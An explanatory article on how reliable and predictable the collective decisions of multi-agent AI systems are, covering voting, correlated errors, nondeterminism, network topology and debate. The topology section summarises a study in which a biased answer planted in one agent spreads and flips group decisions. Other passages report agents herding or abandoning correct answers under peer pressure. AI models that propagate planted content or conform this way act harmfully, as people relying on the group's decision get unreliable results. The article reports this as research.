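# How reliable and predictable are collective decisions made by many AI agents?

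## What a collective decision is, and what it means for one to be reliable

A collective decision is an outcome that holds for a whole group. The members may vote on it, negotiate it, receive it from a coordinator, or reach it through many separate choices without anyone intending it. Juries, parliaments, honeybees choosing a new nest, and computer networks that must agree on which payment came first all make collective decisions. Software developers have recently begun to build groups of AI agents that decide together in fields such as hiring and finance, and researchers have started to ask how reliable their decisions are.

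An agent is a program that repeatedly observes, decides and acts. Most current agents contain a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) describes such agents as systems that can "reason, plan and act with tools". The developer supplies tools such as a web browser, a memory, and a loop that feeds the result of each action back into the model.

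A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose messages or actions affect one another. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a system by a graph of which agents receive which others' answers, a schedule of when each agent speaks, and a rule that turns the final answers into one decision. The same agents may reach a different decision if any of these changes.

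### Five agents and three suppliers

Suppose a company asks five agents to choose one of three suppliers, A, B or C, for a machine part. Each agent reads the same three bids and makes its own choice without consulting the others. Agent 1 picks A, agents 2, 3 and 4 pick B, and agent 5 picks C.

If the company takes a vote on these separate answers, B wins with three votes of five. If the agents talk before voting, agent 5 points out that B's price leaves out freight, agents 2 and 3 switch, and C wins. The company could instead appoint an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others and combines their results. The orchestrator has one agent compare prices and another check delivery times, gives delivery times the most weight, and chooses A. Or the agents could choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. Agent 1 picks A first. Agent 2 leans only slightly towards B, so it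 follows agent 1. Agent 3 sees two choices for A and none for B, and follows too. In the end, all five agents choose A.

The bids and the agents were the same in all four cases. The unanimous result is poor evidence for A, despite looking like the strongest of the four, because four of the five choices repeat the first one. If agent 2 had gone first, the group might have unanimously chosen B.

### Reliability, robustness and predictability

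Suppose B and C would both deliver a sound part and A would not. The group's reliability is the share of repeated runs that end in an acceptable outcome, so if 90 runs in 100 end on B or C, its reliability is 90%. Robustness is how well that figure holds up under faults, hostile members and small changes of input, such as an agent crashing, an agent secretly working for A, or a clerk reformatting the bids. Predictability is how well someone can forecast the outcome from the group's members, its design or its earlier runs.

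The term "predictability" is used in different ways. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide the reliability of single agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. By predictability they mean only that an agent's stated confidence matches its rate of success. Their "consistency" is closer to what predictability means here. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs therefore scores 1, as does an agent that fails in all five, while one that succeeds in four of five scores 0.36.

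A system can be perfectly repeatable and always wrong. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) covers single agents that placed clinical orders, with five identical runs of each task. In 38 sets of runs, the orders differed from run to run but the pass-or-fail verdict stayed the same. In 36 of those sets, all five runs failed, yet a test of only whether the verdict repeated would have given the agents a perfect score.

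A group can also favor the right answer overall but be unreliable in any single run. Suppose that only B is acceptable, and that the group picks B in 60 of 100 runs and splits the rest between A and C. The most common choice across all the runs is correct, but a company that runs the group once has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on a general-assistance benchmark and a customer-service benchmark, and found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs.

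Averages can hide instability in a group as well. Chataigner and colleagues put five copies of the model Gemma-4-12B in a line, each reading the previous one's answer, and had them make yes-or-no predictions about people's income, reoffending and hospital readmission. When they replaced one agent's answer with a sexist one, the final decision flipped in up to 20% of cases. A standard measure of the gap between men and women hardly changed, because the flips offset one another.

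### Getting the same result on a rerun

A company that wants to know in advance what its five agents will choose could run the group twice and compare the results, or test one agent alone and extrapolate. A group can pass one of these tests and fail the other, because the first checks whether the group repeats its choice and the second checks whether one agent's choice predicts the group's.

Reruns differ in the first place because of how language models produce text. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score *w* for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random, with probabilities that depend on a setting called the temperature, *T*:

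P(i) = exp(wᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ / T)

If the names B, A and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent names B about 67% of the time at temperature 1 and 87% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of B approaches 1. At 0, the software takes the token with the highest score.

Output usually still varies at temperature 0, although in principle that setting removes all chance. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI laboratory, traces the remaining variation to the servers. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition. A server handles requests in batches, and the order of addition changes with the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. This shifts the last digits of the scores,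 which is enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

The laboratory asked the model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in the description of his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, and one test load on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

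Such differences can grow larger in agents, because each token becomes part of what the model reads next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a coding agent built on Qwen3-32B typically diverged from its own earlier run at token 9 under the default temperature and at token 32 under temperature 0. Even at temperature 0, the runs could end in different strategies for the same repair. Groups of agents have further sources of variation. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), simulated conversations differed between runs at temperature 0 partly because the agents had new names in each run. Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature at all, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

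Running the agents on a single processor under fixed settings can eliminate all this. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, did so with committees much like the supplier example, with five agents, three options and 20 rounds of discussion. The committee built on Qwen2.5-7B gave identical results on every exact rerun. The researchers then prepared 20 versions of each scenario that kept every fact and changed only wording or layout. Across 12 policy scenarios, these changes often altered the final decision, so the committee was repeatable but not robust to changes in presentation.

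In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) nudged the model's internal state at chosen tokens. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the top two tokens were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one token was well ahead. They followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion, and three led to a different decision. This shows that a change at a single token can alter the decision, but not how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers picked these cases and made the nudges themselves.

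### Foretelling the group from its members

Physicists who study opinions have long treated group outcomes as needing their own explanation. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews many models in which local contacts between individuals produce consensus or fragmentation. Groups of language models behave similarly, and tests of single agents can be badly misleading about how the group will behave.

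*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two randomly drawn agents each name one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The word pairs were chosen for their social meaning, and one pair was "White" and "African". Alone, GPT-4o had no preference between those two. Groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in every run. The outcome with 1,000 agents was therefore highly repeatable, but a test of one agent would have suggested that either word was equally likely. With "straight" and "gay", a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight", while groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

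Large groups do not always reach the same decision when the process is repeated. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents recommend songs from a list of 48 in several parallel "worlds", each starting with no recommendations. When agents chose independently, two groups of 720 ended with almost the same ranking of songs. When each agent could see how many recommendations every song already had, the rankings diverged between worlds for all 13 models tested.

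Both experiments involve hundreds of agents, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The more likely reason is that the agents see different information. In the word game, each agent knows only its own recent encounters, and in a large population early accidents average out. In the song experiment, every agent sees a running total that goes back to the first agent, so an accidental early lead remains visible.

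### Who can see whom

A group's topology is the pattern of which agents can observe or message which others. In a fully connected group, every agent sees every other, which takes 10 links for five agents and 4,950 for a hundred. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which do not communicate directly with one another. An orchestrator with four assistants is an example. In a chain, each agent sees only the one before it. In a scale-free network, most agents have a few links and a handful, called hubs, have very many, as with airports.

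An agent's influence depends a good deal on its position in the network. When Chataigner and colleagues planted the sexist answer at the centre of a star of five Qwen3-8B agents, the outer agents changed their decisions in about 27% of cases. Planting it in one, two or three outer agents had almost no effect on the centre's final decision. In a chain of Gemma-4-26B agents, the effect grew from 17% to 30% of later decisions as the planted answer moved closer to the end. Fully connected groups barely reacted until four of the five agents carried the planted answer. Some of these differences may be due to the schedule rather than the links, because agents in the fully connected group answered three times, beginning with an independent judgement, while agents in the chain answered once.

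More links between agents also make agreement easier. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compared hub networks, chains, hierarchies and other layouts, and found that only the fully connected group reached consensus consistently. But a group can agree on a wrong answer. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-3.5 agents under strong peer influence rose from 70% to 75% when each had six neighbours instead of two. It also found that dense groups became more uniform and may be more easily swayed by a misleading early signal.

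A diagram of message links can understate what agents know. If five agents are linked in a star but all read the same file, they are in practice fully connected.

### How large the groups are

Experiments often use committees of about five agents, and every answer comes from a live call to a model. The cost rises quickly with the number of agents, which is one reason to read large headcounts with care. Hashemi and colleagues used 168,480 live agents in total, but spread them over 13 models and many separate worlds, so no group had more than 1,440 members. Each agent acted once and sent no messages.

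Beyond a few thousand agents, it becomes attractive to replace the language model with a simpler substitute. Flint and colleagues simulated populations of roughly 10,000 by drawing each choice from a stored table of the model's probabilities instead of calling the model. They also list simulated societies of up to hundreds of thousands of agents, and proposed frameworks for millions or even billions. At that scale, readers can infer little from the number of agents about how much each one relies on a language model.

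## Voting on independent answers, and the problem of shared mistakes

The simplest way for a group of agents to decide is to vote without first talking or seeing each other's answers. Often the agents are copies of one language model, all answering the same question. The mathematical case for voting this way goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

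Suppose an odd number of agents, *n*, choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each agent is right with the same probability *p*, and no agent's answer tells us anything about another's mistakes. The majority is then right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the *n* agents are right. Each term is the chance that exactly *k* agents are right, and the sum covers every case in which those agents form a majority.

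If five agents answer independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 83.7% of votes. This total combines the votes in which exactly three agents are right (30.9%), exactly four are right (36.0%), and all five are right (16.8%). With 11 such agents, the majority is right in 92.2% of votes.

According to the theorem, this probability keeps rising as the group grows and approaches 100%. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the original version's assumptions: the agents are equally competent, each is more likely right than wrong, they answer independently, and each chooses between two options. When agents are more often wrong than right, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely. If each agent is right 40% of the time, the majority is right in 32% of votes with five agents and 25% with 11.

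### When the agents share their mistakes

The independence assumption causes the most trouble for language models. Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time, and that in 30% of cases all the agents give the same answer, as if they had copied it from one agent. In the other 70% of cases they answer independently, and a large enough group could approach 100% accuracy by majority vote. In the shared cases the group is right only 70% of the time, whatever its size, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 70% = 91%.

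Agents can also fail together without sharing anything when they answer. Some questions are easy for nearly every agent, and others mislead most of them. A large group will get the misleading questions wrong almost every time, because the typical agent is more likely to be wrong than right on them. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, models such voters by letting the chance of a right answer vary according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The last row of this table applies that model to agents that are right 70% of the time overall.

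| How the answers depend on one another | 1 agent | 5 agents | 11 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 83.7% | 92.2% | 100% |
| All agents share one draw 30% of the time | 70% | 79.6% | 85.5% | 91% |
| Agents answer separately, but questions differ in difficulty | 70% | 74.4% | 75.8% | 77% |

The two lower rows have the same error correlation, ρ = 0.3. This number is 0 when two agents' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when the agents are always wrong on the same questions. Statisticians use it to convert a group of *n* correlated voters into an effective number of independent ones:

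effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of the share of correct votes. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the share varies as much as it would in a smaller group of independent voters. A hundred agents with ρ = 0.3 count as 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, independent voters. Adding more agents cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3 here.

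The effective number is a useful warning, but it can't be converted directly into accuracy. Three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time would be right in 78% of votes, while accuracy in the two lower rows of the table levels off at 91% and 77%. A vote's accuracy depends on which questions the agents get wrong together, and the correlation between pairs doesn't fully determine that.

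Both kinds of dependence appear when one model answers the same question several times and the answers are put to a vote. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) studied cases where a model's repeated answers agreed on something false. For the open-weight models (those anyone can download), it traced essentially all of this agreement to the model's tendency to give a particular wrong answer to each question, with no extra link between the answers. Sampling new answers from the model doesn't remove that tendency.

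*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design from the company Lyzr, nevertheless assumes that different random seeds make errors independent. On that assumption, it calculates that five agents, each with a 5% error rate, would reach a wrong majority about 0.1% of the time. If the agents shared one draw 30% of the time, as in the example above, the majority would be wrong 1.6% of the time.

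### How often language models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs agreed on the wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among wrong answers. Across 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed, which suggests that making models more accurate will not by itself prevent shared mistakes.

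Shared mistakes make voting less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority of the 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, including many that the majority got wrong.

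Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence is lost when models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

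Ambiguous sentences could explain some of this, because Kohli treated an answer as correct when it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. But on the sentences where at least 80% of the humans agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.7 voters. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number of voters slightly, to 1.9.

These shared mistakes make unanimous votes less trustworthy than they look. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had made mistakes independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found higher error rates in medicine. It collected eight candidate answers to each question in three sets of medical questions. All eight agreed on more than half of the questions, and between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's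 advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous votes. Showing it retrieved documents that argued against its answer worked better, overturning 14–27% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3–6% of the right ones.

Agents built on the same model can also make the same choices when their options are practically unlimited. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch (a separate working copy of the code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a third experiment, the agents had to build something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can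 compile itself.

These choices were not votes and had no right answer, but they show how little 30 agents may differ when they share the same model, instructions and starting point. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

### Whether mixing models helps

Replacing copies of one model with several different models reduces shared mistakes. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared repeated answers from a single strong model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 for the six. By the formula above, any number of copies could count as at most 1.25 independent voters, while the mixed group could reach about 2.4. When each side cast three votes, the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate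 on average. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied teams of up to 30 agents built on small open models. Of the changes they tried, only combining three model families raised the ceiling on a team's effective size.

The gain easily disappears if the added models are weaker. Chen formed every trio from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On a hard multiple-choice test, the majority scored 10 points worse on average because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. This comparison is a little unfair to voting because it picks the best member after seeing the results, while a company that can't test its models beforehand may not know which one to trust.

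Adding more families also soon stops helping much. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of voters fell from 2.2 to 1.9. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. This fits with Chen's figures, in which mixing families takes a group from slightly over one effective voter to slightly over two.

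Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may barely change the outcome. They studied pairs of models that check the same claims, and asked how often both accept a false one. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both models would accept a false claim by coincidence, and the second is the effect of correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Coincidence alone would lead both to accept 4% of them, and a correlation of 0.36 raises the total to 9.8%. Replacing one model with another that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces the total to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%, the total returns to 9.8%.

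Gorbett and colleagues found a small effect of this kind across 15 open-weight models. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its text. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

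Voting also cannot produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. Chen gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. On 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of the 79. A model that doesn't know the answer can sometimes guess it from a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may overstate how well voting works.

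Giving the same model different examples and context can also create variety. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) did this with three versions of one model that classified speakers at city council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each version's mistakes were unique to it. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single version. The company choosing a supplier could therefore benefit from giving its five agents different documents to start from, as well as using different models.

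### Voting on every small step

On a long task, agents can vote on each step before moving to the next, instead of voting once on the finished answer. This matters because small error rates compound. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and practically no chance of completing a million.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a voting rule called "first to ahead by *k*". For each step, the system collects answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. To see how reliable this is, suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, there is only one possible wrong answer, and the votes are independent.

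Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k*. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, and its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by *k*, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever its length. Since every winning sequence has a losing twin, the chance that the right answer wins is

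P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The same expression applies to an ordinary vote once the result is known, with *k* replaced by the margin of victory. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right in 93.8% of votes overall, but in only 84.5% of votes that split 8 to 6. Under these assumptions, a 2 to 0 majority is equally likely to be right, because the margin is the same.

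When *p* = 0.99, raising the required lead *k* by one vote divides the odds of a wrong step by 99. Going from *k* = 3 to *k* = 4 cuts the error rate from about one step in 970,000 to about one in 96 million, and raises the chance that a million steps all succeed from 36% to 99%. The average number of votes per step rises from 3.1 to 4.1. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few additional votes per step.

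Meyerson and colleagues tested the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent ran on a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. It received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned a single move and the resulting position. With *k* = 3, the system completed all the moves without an error. A lead of three was enough because the model erred only on the order of once in 1,000 steps.

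The agents had to vote on one move at a time to keep the amount of computation manageable. If each agent planned several moves at once, two answers would count as the same only if every move matched. Each added move would make matches rarer, and the expected amount of computation would grow exponentially.

The votes on a given step must also be nearly independent. In an early check on 10,000 random steps, two runs of the model never failed on the same step. In the full puzzle, however, more steps than expected had two wrong answers in the first two votes, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these repeated failures by discarding any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

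Such steps are dangerous because voting amplifies whichever answer the agents favor. If the agents get a step right only 40% of the time, voting gets it right 23% of the time at *k* = 3 and 16% at *k* = 4. One such step among a million would probably ruin the run, and raising *k* would make failure more likely.

The method therefore suits tasks that someone can split in advance into small steps, where a program can compare the answers exactly and the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. A short conventional program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and the agents did not have to find the strategy themselves. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) applied a similar idea to computing MD5, a standard algorithm for turning data into a short fingerprint. One agent kept track of the calculation over 196 calls, and copies of gpt-oss-120b computed each operation three times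 and took the majority answer. It is much harder to see how to split choosing a supplier or designing a new product into steps like these.

### How the voting rule changes the outcome

With more than two options, the winner can depend on how the votes are counted. Suppose nine agents rank the three suppliers. Four prefer A, then B, then C. Three prefer C, then B, then A. Two prefer B, then C, then A.

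- Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, A wins with four votes.
- Under instant-runoff voting, the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its votes move to the next choice. B drops out, and C beats A by five to four.
- Under the Borda count, each first place earns two points and each second place one. B wins with 11 points, against eight each for A and C.
- Under approval voting, each agent supports as many options as it likes. If every agent approves its top two, B wins with all nine votes.

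The rules have usually differed less than this in tests with language models. In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had ten copies of a model rank the answers to multiple-choice questions. For GPT-4 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, a single randomly chosen agent was right 75.6% of the time, plurality 82.5%, and five other rules based on rankings 81.9%. Copies of one model probably tend to agree on first place, so the rules usually select the same answer.

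The form of the ballot mattered more. When Zhao and colleagues asked copies of the small model Llama 3 8B to score each answer on a science test instead of ranking the answers, accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 71.3% for plurality voting and 66.2% for a single agent. Scoring did not reduce GPT-4's accuracy on the same test.

The choice of rule matters more when there is no correct answer, such as when people with different tastes have to agree on one restaurant. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave GPT, Claude and Qwen models a group's preferences and asked them to choose for the group, without specifying a rule. In one experiment, every choice was consistent with one of two rules, but the share consistent with the same rule was 56% for one model, 27% for another and 61% for the third. A group that lets a model decide how to combine its preferences may therefore get a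 different outcome depending on which model it uses.

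## Discussion before deciding: when talking helps and when it destabilises

A vote counts only the answers agents already have. If four of the company's five agents prefer supplier B, and only the fifth has noticed that B's price leaves out freight, B wins four to one. In a discussion, the fifth agent could persuade the others, but they could also talk it out of a correct answer.

### How a debate works

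Most experiments use a procedure called multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. In the version that *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes, it runs as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question privately.
2. Each agent reads everyone's answers, usually with the reasoning behind them.
3. All the agents keep or revise their answers at the same time.
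4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The group adopts the most common final answer.

In some variants each agent reads only a few of the others, or a central agent combines the answers after every round.

Each round of discussion requires another answer from every agent. Three agents that answer once and revise twice produce nine answers, so a fair test compares their debate with a vote among nine independent answers, not three.

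### Whether debate beats a plain vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medicine. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran three-agent debates with 23 small open-weight models and compared them with votes that counted as many answers as the debates produced. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model on 1,000 hard multiple-choice questions and compared the best score each method reached with a similar amount of computing.

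| Study | Model | One agent | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% (best of nine versions) |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% (best of nine versions) |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 small models | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3% | 68.7% | 70.0% |

Debate beat a single agent in every row, but it beat the vote only in the last. That lead of 1.3 points, or 13 questions in 1,000, could well be chance. The first two rows are the least favorable to debate, because the vote used only the five private answers and still beat debaters who went on to revise theirs. Much of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time, while a debate in which every agent saw all the others' answers scored 76% after two rounds of revision and 67%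 after three. On medicine and common sense, the same model did slightly better with debate.

Some of debate's poor results may come from technical faults. Ferreira and colleagues noticed that long transcripts had exceeded the amount of text their models could read, without triggering an error message. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points before they fixed this and was about level with it afterwards.

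Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why debate might add nothing. Picture an agent's opinion as an urn of ten balls, seven marked with the right answer and three with a wrong one. To answer, the agent draws a ball and puts it back, so it is right 70% of the time. Now five identical agents each read all five answers and add one matching ball to their own urn for every answer they read. On average 3.5 of the five answers are right, so the average share of right balls becomes

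(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 70%

which is what it was before. In a lucky debate all five answers are right and the share rises to 80%. In an unlucky one only two are right, and it falls to 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. If *pₜ* is an agent's chance of answering correctly after round *t*, then

E[pₜ | everything up to round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁

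The result holds only if an agent is as likely to be right as the agents it reads are on average. This is true when the agents are identical and all read one another.

The group's vote can get worse even though each agent is still right 70% of the time. After one exchange, all five urns contain the same five new balls, so the agents are more likely to be wrong together. In this example, the majority of the private answers is right 83.7% of the time, compared with 82.6% after one exchange.

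All of this assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. If agents do weigh the reasons, and right answers tend to come with better arguments, more agents will switch to right answers than to wrong ones, and the group will drift towards the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who model debate as a way for agents to infer the hidden idea behind a question. They show that debate does better than a majority vote under certain conditions. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents respond to what they read.

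The experiments suggest that real agents are somewhere in between. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the average agent's accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as a martingale would. Ferreira and colleagues found that debaters corrected more mistakes than they introduced. Teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of copies of one model. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% and stayed there through five rounds.

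A first round of discussion can help, but collecting additional independent answers usually helps about as much and uses fewer tokens, because debaters have to reread one another's arguments. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as a vote of the same size. Across 80 mixed teams, debate was one percentage point less accurate than a vote among the same models.

Debate would be much more accurate if agents kept their correct answers. When Choi and colleagues froze every correct answer as soon as it appeared, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. In practice, this would require already knowing the answers. A more realistic method is to have agents keep any answer that matches the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy to 76%, about the same as the plain vote. But it also protects a wrong majority, and according to *Minority Sentinel* (2026),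 debaters already tend to abandon correct minority answers under social pressure.

### Facts that only one member knows

In these tests every agent reads the same question, so the agents have little to tell one another. Discussion can help more when members know different things, as when one agent noticed the missing freight. Psychologists have studied this situation for decades with a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone knows favor the wrong option and the facts that favor the right one are split among the members.

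Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example with three people, seven facts in favor of option A and four in favor of option B. All three know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each also knows two facts for A that nobody else knows. Each person therefore sees four facts for B and three for A, and prefers B. If they pooled everything, they would see seven facts for A and four for B.

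In one experiment, groups of four students chose one of three candidates for student body president. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose the candidate with the most good qualities. When each member received only a quarter of the facts in that candidate's favor, 18% did. The students knew that others might have different information, but discussion often increased support for a weaker candidate. In groups where each member's facts favored the same weaker candidate, his support rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

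One reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each of four people has an independent 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 87% of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 40% of the time. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

Language models do the same. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 hidden-profile tasks and tested 15 models on them. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town's residents. All four know that West City and East Town are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another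 knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. The group must combine these facts to see that it should take the driveway to North Hill.

Groups were right 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents given all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The groups' errors came more from failing to share facts than from reasoning badly about them. When every agent had to reveal everything it knew in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 4% to 93%.

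Asking the agents to be open helped less. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 23% after 15 rounds of ordinary discussion, 37% when they knew that their information might differ, and 47% when told to share everything. Longer discussion did not help, and accuracy was only 13% after 20 rounds. Human groups scored 39% on the same tasks, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts.

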